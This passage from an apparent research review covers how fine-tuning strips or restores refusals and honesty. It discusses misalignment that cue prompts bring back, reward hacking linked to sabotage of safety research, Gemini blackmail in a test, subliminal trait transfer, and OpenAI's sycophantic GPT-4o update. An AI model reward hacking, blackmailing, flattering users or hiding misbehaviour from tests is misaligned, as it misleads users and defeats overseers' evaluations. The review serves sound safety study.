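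Copying the safe model's state after the final layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. A figure close to 100% was almost guaranteed unless fine-tuning had greatly altered how that state is converted into next-token scores, because the scores depend only on the state and the conversion. Patches at earlier layers had smaller effects, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers push it towards compliance. None of the patches can show that refusal survived in the fine-tuned model, because the copied activity came from the safe one. The logit lens is better evidence on that point.

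### Recovery from a handful of examples

Retraining is a more direct test of whether the old conduct has been erased. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in both Llama and Qwen. After fine-tuning on 5,000, fifty safety examples were enough. Fifty times as much fine-tuning data therefore didn't require fifty times as many safety examples, as it might have if every batch had further weakened the models' tendency to refuse.

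Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had already found something similar in a model fine-tuned on ten examples to take on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the repair to one example, in which the assistant declines to explain how to bypass security checks. They used a search procedure to pick it from 256 candidates and trained on it for ten passes. The attack success rates below are in per cent.

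| Study | Model | Harmful or harmless training | Refusals used in repair | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Align-256 | 100 harmless | 10 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 0.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 on obedience | 10 | 0 | 100 | about 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful | 1 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 100 harmful | 1 | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
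| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful | 1 | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

In the one-example study, Llama models that had learned to write database queries from data mixed with harmful examples scored 97.3% on that task before the repair and 97.1% after it. The zero scores therefore didn't come from models refusing everything. The repair also worked on models that had been trained on 1,000 harmful examples.

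Mistral and Qwen are the most suggestive cases. The same example returned each model to roughly its own original level, rather than to zero or a common level. We would expect this if the example had uncovered an old disposition, though Mistral may simply be harder to teach.

Refusal may also be so simple that a model can learn it afresh from one example. Zhang and colleagues compared the training update from their single refusal with the average update from the whole safety set, and found that the main directions overlapped by 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. This suggests that training on almost any refusal changes the model in much the same way. Their mathematical account of the quick repair relies on the small number of directions involved and doesn't assume that the model was safe before. By that account, a model that had never refused anything might learn nearly as fast.

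The drop in attack success when a reply starts with "I'm sorry" is even weaker evidence that the old conduct survived. Guo and colleagues infer from it that the model's representations of safety were intact, but a model trained on enough human writing will tend to follow an apology with a refusal, regardless of how it usually behaves.

The Align-256 Llama's knowledge didn't return with its refusals. Fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples had cut its MMLU score to 30.6%, and the score was still only 32.7% after 50 safety examples had restored the refusals. Those examples contained nothing like an exam question, however, so some of the knowledge may have been recoverable by other means.

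Zheng and colleagues designed a better test of this, using facts about invented people. They taught a model 100,000 biographies, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this second task. The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half, whose facts the retraining couldn't have supplied. After this retraining, even the model from the end of the second task scored 96%, so it had kept the facts and lost the habit of answering in the right way.

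Emergent misalignment also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a Qwen model that had learned to give reckless financial advice became well behaved again after about 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the reckless ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, so part of it had come from the length of the answers.

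*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports another repair, which used no safe examples. The researchers took 800 of the unsafe exchanges that had misaligned a model and trained the model to match a well-behaved teacher's probabilities for every next word in them. Misalignment fell from about 75% to nearly zero in Llama-3.1-8B. But the teacher's probabilities contain a lot of information about how to behave, so the model could have learned its good conduct from them instead of recovering its own.

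### Hidden first, then worn away

Old learning can also be partly hidden and partly erased. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on biographies of new people whose details overlapped only with those in B. The model's recall of A collapsed. With further training it partly returned, although the model never saw A again, and then it slowly and permanently declined.

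A simplified version of the model explains why. Each fact has a key, the internal pattern that the model uses to look it up:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All facts share the part μ, while $e_i$ belongs to one fact, and α determines how much they have in common. If δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts, the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact moves at approximately

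$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}=-\alpha\,\bar\delta .$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together and keep their relative positions. This common shift makes the model favour the new answers, which hides the old ones. Once the model has learned the new facts, a normalisation step in the network causes training to reverse the shift. But smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting damage. In a full-sized version of the experiment, subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse.

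Palit and colleagues studied facts rather than conduct. If refusal or honesty followed the same pattern, a single correction would restore nearly all of the lost behavior soon after fine-tuning, but less of it later.

### Steering a misaligned model towards honesty

Steering can also test whether the old conduct survives, without retraining. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios. In each, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The researchers wrote two versions of the model's instructions, one to report truthfully and one to deflect. They then used a simple classifier to find the direction *v* that best separated the model's activity in the two cases, and the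 boundary *m* between them.

For each token, the researchers measured how far the activity *h* extends along *v*, ρ = *h* · *v*, and intervened only if ρ was below *m*. One method moved the activity to a fixed target *s* on the honest side, and the other reflected it across the boundary, with α controlling how far:

$$h'=h+(s-\rho)\,v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,v$$

They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, steered it with the direction from the original model, and measured its honesty on MASK.

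| Llama-3.3-70B | Honest on MASK (%) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2 | 40.7 |
| Steered to a target | 79.4 | 24.2 |
| Steered by reflection | 74.6 | 20.8 |

The direction still worked after fine-tuning. Steering the original model in a separate test produced MASK scores of 81.2% and 75.5%, so the misaligned model, at 79.4%, responded almost as well. That score was higher than the model had ever reached without steering, so steering added honesty rather than just restoring the old conduct. Steering to a target also lowered the original model's MMLU score by about 16 points, compared with 3 for reflection, so some of the change came with a loss of skill.

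The misaligned answers are harder to explain as a pure override. More than half of them remained after steering, even though the push towards honesty was strong enough to overshoot on MASK. If the financial training had only added one new tendency on top of intact conduct, and steering had cancelled that tendency, the rate should have returned to zero. The training must have also changed something that the steering direction doesn't control. Nadaf similarly found that blocking a persona subspace after training removed only 36% of the misalignment.

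The misalignment that remains after honesty steering could have a cause other than erasure. A reckless adviser may sincerely believe the advice, so honesty alone wouldn't stop them from giving it. Vetter and colleagues returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment by steering single persona features, although not every feature that caused misalignment could reliably remove it. The partial recovery therefore rules out a single override that honesty steering can fully remove, but not several overrides at once.

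### Misalignment that a cue can bring back

A repair may also leave the new conduct in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. The repaired models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, when the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the insecure-code data.

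That is about ten answers out of 2,400, and the clearest cases came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the repair was probably incomplete. But it removed nearly all of the bad conduct, even in the setting most likely to bring it out.

Mixing harmless conversations with the insecure code hid far more misalignment. When the code made up 20% of the training data and the conversations the rest, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the usual questions but rose to 22.3% with the Python instruction, and GPT-4.1's rose to 31.2% with that instruction. These models were trained on both kinds of data at once, so they may have learned from the beginning to misbehave only around code. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the usual tests can miss misalignment than that misalignment stays dormant after a later repair.

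Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model scored as well as the original on TruthfulQA.

The same study revises the result of one of the main control experiments for emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed well behaved. When the test questions included a similar teaching note, GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the original finding mostly holds for the model in which Betley and colleagues reported it.

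Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't adopt it more generally. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the same formatting as those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples nearly eliminated this when the test had no system prompt. Using that sentence as the system prompt during the test raised the rate to almost 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes made the Hitler persona return.

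Fine-tuning may override a model's old conduct without erasing it, and later training to repair the model may do the same to the conduct that fine-tuning added. A recovery test that uses only ordinary questions can't detect this remaining conduct, so it should also include prompts that resemble the harmful training data.

### What a quick recovery proves

One example of refusing a request about security checks can't teach a model that fraud and child abuse are harmful too. Since training on that example restored refusals across all these subjects, the model must still have been able to recognise which requests to refuse. This is the firmest conclusion from the recovery tests, and it supports the routing account. The tests don't show whether the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it survived, because fine-tuning could have destroyed that link and the one example could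 have rebuilt it.

To separate the two, researchers need a control like the one Jain and colleagues used for counting. They could train a model that follows instructions but has never learned to refuse on the same ten refusals. If it learned as quickly as the damaged model, researchers could not tell from the speed of recovery whether refusals had survived. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a control. Guo and colleagues also tested only models with seven or eight billion weights.

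Researchers have studied the recovery of candour and warmth much less. The MASK results cover honesty in one misaligned model. Herbster and colleagues also steered models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide a particular behaviour. An investigator that could use the honesty direction discovered the behaviour 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% without steering, so at least some of the suppressed candour was still available. Their compassion experiments used a system prompt to make models dismissive, which left the weights unchanged, so they did not test whether warmth survives fine-tuning.

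None of these studies tried to restore candour to a model that training for warmth had made sycophantic. Results on refusal are a poor guide to whether that would work, because corrections of users' false beliefs vary far more than refusals do.

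## Is the cause the content of the data or the training itself?

If a model starts flattering users after fine-tuning, its developer can change the examples or how the model trains on them. To choose well, the developer needs to know which one caused the flattery. Content here means the text of the examples, including the prompts, the answers and any accompanying instructions. Process means everything else about the training, such as the objective, the learning rate, the number of updates and which weights may change.

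The only reliable way to tell whether the content or the training itself is the cause is to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Two comparisons from earlier sections changed the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-trained models and EMERGE's matched controls saw much the same prompts as the models that went wrong, but mostly behaved well. So the answers clearly matter for warmth and malice. Harmless data is a harder case because nothing in the examples resembles the fault that follows.

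### Changing the examples

One explanation for lost refusals is gradient conflict. On this account, a few examples in a harmless dataset happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful examples would, and those few do the damage. Guo and colleagues tested this by ranking the examples in Alpaca. For each one they computed the gradient of the loss on its answer, $g_z$, and compared it with a gradient from an openly harmful dataset, $g_{\text{harm}}$:

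$$\text{conflict}(z)=\frac{g_z\cdot g_{\text{harm}}}{\lVert g_z\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert}$$

They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 lowest-ranked examples, and repeated the test with a second ranking method from another team. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Starting model | Random 100 | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
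|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Align-256 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Align-10k | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing the examples by the first ranking lowered attack success by up to 29 points, but more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded, so a few unusual examples can't be causing all the damage. Content could still be the cause, because the ranking is only relative. If nearly every Alpaca example pushes the model towards answering whatever it is asked, the bottom 100 will too. The second ranking is less convincing than the first, since its "safest" examples did more harm than random ones to the Align-10k model.

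Changing the process had a larger effect than changing the examples. In the Align-256 model, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning cut attack success from 85.7% to 24.5%. (The two runs also differed in learning rate and batch size, so this comparison changes several parts of the process at once.)

The benefit of better examples depends on the training method, so the damage can't be divided into fixed shares, such as two-thirds from process and one-third from content. Better examples lowered attack success by 29 percentage points under full fine-tuning, but they couldn't lower it that much under LoRA, where the rate was only 24.5% to begin with. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Its size is unknown because Guo and colleagues didn't report LoRA training on the low-conflict examples.

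Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for emergent misalignment, using answers written by people. They collected chemistry questions from an online forum and paired each with its most upvoted or most downvoted answer. Training on the downvoted answers made models more misaligned, so the quality of the answers mattered. But the upvoted answers also caused broad misalignment, which must come from something both sets shared, perhaps the style of forum posts or the training itself.

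### Changing the objective

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the data fixed while changing the objective, the loss that training minimises. They compared six objectives on several small models, using LoRA and the same learning rate throughout, with up to 800,000 tokens of training data from school maths, engineering, law or cybersecurity.

The first objective was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added a penalty for departing from the original model:

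$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much their answers to prompt *x* differ. Two more objectives used pairs of answers, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to raise the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does this and also trains on the preferred answer in the usual way. The fifth objective put a label such as "safe" in front of each prompt, and the sixth inserted instructions to misbehave into about half of the prompts.

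The objectives hardly differed in safety up to about 50,000 training tokens, but they differed more with 400,000 tokens or more of maths. The team measured "persona drift" by how often Llama-3.1-8B chose answers typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this score the most, while ORPO and the divergence penalty did not change it significantly at any point. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable under all six objectives, so the drift was narrow.

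The data weren't quite the same for every objective. DPO and ORPO models were also trained on unsafe answers labelled as rejected, which teaches safety directly, and the sixth objective changed the prompts. Only the divergence penalty used the same examples as ordinary fine-tuning and changed only the loss. That comparison is good evidence that the training process can determine whether a set of correct maths solutions alters a model's apparent personality.

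The results on harmful requests are much weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the divergence penalty limited how much more vulnerable the model became to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But averaged over all amounts of maths training, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the penalty and 8.5% without it, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. On the other three subjects, attacks succeeded between 10.8% and 12.4% of the time for all six objectives. ORPO looked safer after long maths training, with attacks succeeding 8.7% of the time at 800,000 tokens, but the model then solved only 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with added instructions to misbehave.

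The penalty may have protected personality better than it protected refusal because it compares the two models only on training prompts, which were maths problems. Nothing directly kept the model's answers to harmful requests from changing.

### Changing what the act means

In other experiments, researchers kept the bad act in the training and changed only its apparent meaning. The act was reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might make its program exit before any tests can run.

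*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with flaws that allowed cheating. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When a system prompt during training presented the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. This is the best-known form of inoculation prompting, a technique Anthropic has used to train its production models.

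Jose and Stastny reproduced the result in Llama-3.3-70B. They made the test cases for 103 coding problems incorrect, so that honest solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They trained three groups of five models. The first group had no excuse for cheating. The second had a prompt that included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The third trained on a repaired version of the tasks in which the cheats didn't work. They then tested the models in simulated situations, such as one where a trading assistant could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

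Cheating without an excuse raised misalignment. The models with an excuse cheated too, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore not a sufficient cause, since the models that never learned to cheat also went through it. Cheating alone is not sufficient either, since the models with an excuse cheated. That leaves the combination of cheating and a context in which cheating is wrong.

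However, Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. The comparison also doesn't quite isolate the effect of meaning, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on answers it has written itself. A prompt that permits cheating changes those answers, and can make the model learn to cheat sooner.

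The prompt may also work for a simpler reason, which doesn't require the model to understand permission. If an instruction already makes the model produce the bad behaviour, the model has less left to learn from training. For example, if an instruction raises the probability of a target word from 0.1 to 0.9, the size of the gradient on that word's output score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the weights change much less.

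Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, support this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it would have otherwise but hardly any briefer. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to limit the learning of that trait more. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code while telling them they were malicious and evil. This prevented misalignment in ordinary tests, even though the instruction gave no acceptable reason for writing insecure code.

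Jose and Stastny tried to supply the same excuse before the reinforcement learning, by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model accepted the idea by every measure they tried. It praised reward hacking, defended it in debate, and approved of its own cheating. After learning to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than the models that had received no excuse. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. A permutation test gave *p* = 0.008, about the lowest value possible with so few runs.

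The documents had already made the model worse on one of the tests before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between reward hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. Documents were able to create a new association in a control experiment, where they linked reward hacking to particular ethical views and models that learned to cheat took up those views.

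Another possible reason is that an inoculation prompt is present during training and absent afterwards, so the model can learn to misbehave only when it sees the prompt. A belief stored in the weights is always present, so the model can't use it to tell one situation from another. This explanation fits a test by Tan and colleagues, in which inoculated models became misaligned again when told "You are evil."

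Dubiński and colleagues found that this leftover misalignment depends partly on whether the model wrote its own training answers. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that told it to do so. Under the same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers, and 21.6% if Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had written them. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

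### Changing the teacher

Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's answers. Even if they filter out answers that show an unwanted trait, the student may still acquire it. Google DeepMind researchers investigated this in Gemini and report in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* that most of the model's safety-relevant traits come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They don't claim that this holds for other companies' models.

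The next report in the series, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model doubted that the year was 2026, often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. Olmo 3, an open model, showed little date confusion or blackmail.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only where the answers came from. The trained model showed date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely didn't when they were Olmo's original answers, which came from two other open models. When the answers came from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, it behaved broadly like the model that wrote them. Since the prompts and the starting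 model were the same each time, the answers must have caused the difference.

Distress, however, depended mainly on the prompts. It fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, while changing the teacher made little difference. A single dataset can therefore pass on one trait through its answers and another through its choice of prompts.

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that had led to role-play. The researchers think Gemini blackmails largely because it is inclined to play along with a dramatic scenario.

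Lost ability doesn't seem to explain the fall in blackmail. Gemini trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often, and when it did notice, it was less likely to blackmail. Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity, so its lack of blackmail is little evidence about its values.

In the persona selection model, each training answer shifts the odds between characters. This could explain why replacing answers works when deleting them doesn't. Suppose each of the 10,000 Gemini answers makes a Gemini-like character 1% more likely. Deleting 734 of them leaves 9,266, which still raise the odds by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. But if each replacement answer accepts that it is 2026 and so lowers the odds by 20%, the 734 replacements multiply them by about 10⁻⁷¹, more than cancelling the increase from the other answers. These numbers are invented, and real models don't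 update so neatly. A more ordinary explanation is that mild forms of the behaviour remain in the other answers and spread once the clear examples are gone. Google DeepMind could not tell which explanation was right.

Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

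As the team explain in *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier summary, this happens only when teacher and student start from the same base model. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Let both start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's trait consist of a small change Δ to them. On any prompts, including lists of numbers, the teacher's output scores then differ from the original ones by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's scores, its weights change by

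$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge 0 .$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher's weights, and will usually move it closer, whatever the prompts are about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its *J* is different.

Google DeepMind counts its own results as evidence against subliminal learning, although it would explain why filters fail to remove signals that readers can't see in the data. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights, and Kimi and GLM aren't Gemini models. The students also scored lower than their teachers for date confusion and higher for blackmail.

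It is also unclear whether the data or the training method causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to the training method. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 show the effect reliably. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear and acknowledge that the traits they chose, such as favourite animals, were simple.

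### Predicting the change before training

If content causes a change, it should be possible to find the risky examples in advance. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, from May 2026, gives each example a score for how far it would push a model towards unsafe behaviour. The researchers first train one copy of the model on safety data and another on harmful data. The changes in the weights define a safe direction and a dangerous one. They then compute the update Δ*W* that a single example would cause in each weight matrix *m*, and compare it with both:

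$$\text{risk}(z)=\sum_m \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert}\cdot\big(\hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\big)$$

Dividing by the size of the update matters, because short answers otherwise get high scores whether or not they are risky.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and used LoRA to train a separate model on each group. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, for one of the two dangerous directions they tried.

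| Model and data | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

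When both dangerous directions were included, attack success fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in 10 of 12 cases, and the average gap between those two groups was 49.9 points. Scores from Qwen also ranked the examples correctly for Llama, and scores from Llama did the same for Qwen. Scores from a model with 8 billion weights worked for models with 14 and 32 billion. A developer could therefore screen data with less compute by using a small model.

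This is strong evidence that content matters even within "harmless" data, but the reason may be that some examples in these datasets are less harmless than assumed. An off-the-shelf model that rates how safe an answer reads produced an average gap nearly as large, 43.8 points, although it put all five groups in the right order in only one of six cases.

Zhang and colleagues tried to forecast which test questions a model would answer badly after harmful training. They recorded the original model's internal activity $a_i$ as it read each question *i*, measured it along 150 random directions $d_j$, and fitted a formula of the form

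$$\text{score}_i \approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{150} w_j\,(a_i\cdot d_j)^2 ,$$

where the score is the alignment of the model's later answers. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. So part of the outcome depends on how the model already represents a question. The rest must come from elsewhere, and the training data is an obvious source, since different datasets misalign the same model on different questions.

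Their other measurements suggest how the two combine. When the original model represented a question much like the training prompts, training shifted both representations in much the same way. If this is right, a model that learns to answer medical questions recklessly will change most on questions it represents as medical.

The third method predicts how far a trait spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from several families on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the number of passes and other settings. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of bad answers in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another subject, then approximately

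$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the results for all five models fell close to one straight line for each of the 14 pairs of subjects, and each line explained at least 90% of the variation.

The more useful test is to fit a line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. The line explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose unsafe medical advice rose with a slope of only 0.16 after training on extreme sports, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The rule also isn't strictly a forecast, because $p_{\text{in}}$ is known only after training.

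In an invented example, the curve has α = −2 and β = 0.6. When half of the answers in the training subject are bad, about 2% are bad elsewhere. The figure elsewhere rises to 13% when 93% are bad in the training subject, and to 44% when 99.9% are. Most of the increase elsewhere therefore comes during the last seven percentage points in the training subject. This may help explain why Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training with most of the task learned and little misalignment, although they measured the task differently.

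### Where content and process interact

In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, most changes to the training process reduced the spread of bad advice to other subjects mainly by reducing how well the model learned it. Lower learning rates, weight decay and LoRA all worked this way, moving a model along the line that relates learning to spread without changing the line itself. For unsafe advice, the choice of layers did change the line. Training only three late layers gave a flatter line than training only three early ones in all ten pairs of subjects. In the invented example, lowering the slope from 0.6 to 0.37 would cut the rate of bad advice in other subjects from 44% to 20% without changing what the model learned in the subject it was trained on.

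Sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, whichever layers were updated. Changing the layers therefore limited the spread of reckless advice but not of sycophancy, so a remedy that works for the first may have no effect on the second.

Data and training interact differently when a model loses its refusals. The risk scores suggest that careful selection can make training on harmless data almost perfectly safe, whereas Guo and colleagues' least conflicting examples still broke refusal more than half the time. Besides using different rankings and tests, the two teams trained differently. The scoring team used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues changed all the weights at a fairly high learning rate. When the scoring team changed all the weights of a Qwen model at a tenth of that rate, the attack success rate was only 10.7% even with the riskiest examples, and 2.6%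 with the safest. It seems that harsh training can break refusal with almost any data and gentle training does little harm even with risky data, so the choice of examples matters most between those extremes.

The content of the data better explains which new behaviour appears. No learning rate or choice of layers would by itself make a model doubt the date or prefer owls, and the effects of reward hacking depended on the instructions around it. The training process better explains how much of its old conduct a model loses when nothing in the data contradicts that conduct. The upvoted chemistry answers don't fit this division well, since they produced broad misalignment without obviously teaching it. Training one model on both the riskiest and the safest examples, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning at several learning rates, would directly measure how content and process interact.

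## Noticing and tracing a change in a model already in use

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew what they had changed. A company that updates a model already in use often changes several things at once, and may learn that something has gone wrong only when users complain. Its engineers then have to work backwards from the behaviour to a cause. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations, one into flattery and the other into mentions of goblins.

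### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning, based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

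The covariance formula from the third view shows how this could happen even if each change passed its own test. Suppose the total reward is a weighted mix,

$$r=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}},$$

and that replies agreeing with a user's false belief score 0.5 points lower than corrections on the primary signal but 1 point higher on thumbs. With *w* at 0.1, agreeing replies score 0.35 points lower overall, so training discourages them. A change that raises *w* to 0.25 still leaves them 0.125 points behind. Two such changes together raise *w* to 0.4, which puts agreeing replies 0.1 points ahead, and training now encourages them. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't give the real weights.

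Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

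OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It released the model because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' approval. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings will flatter more and also do better in a trial that counts those ratings.

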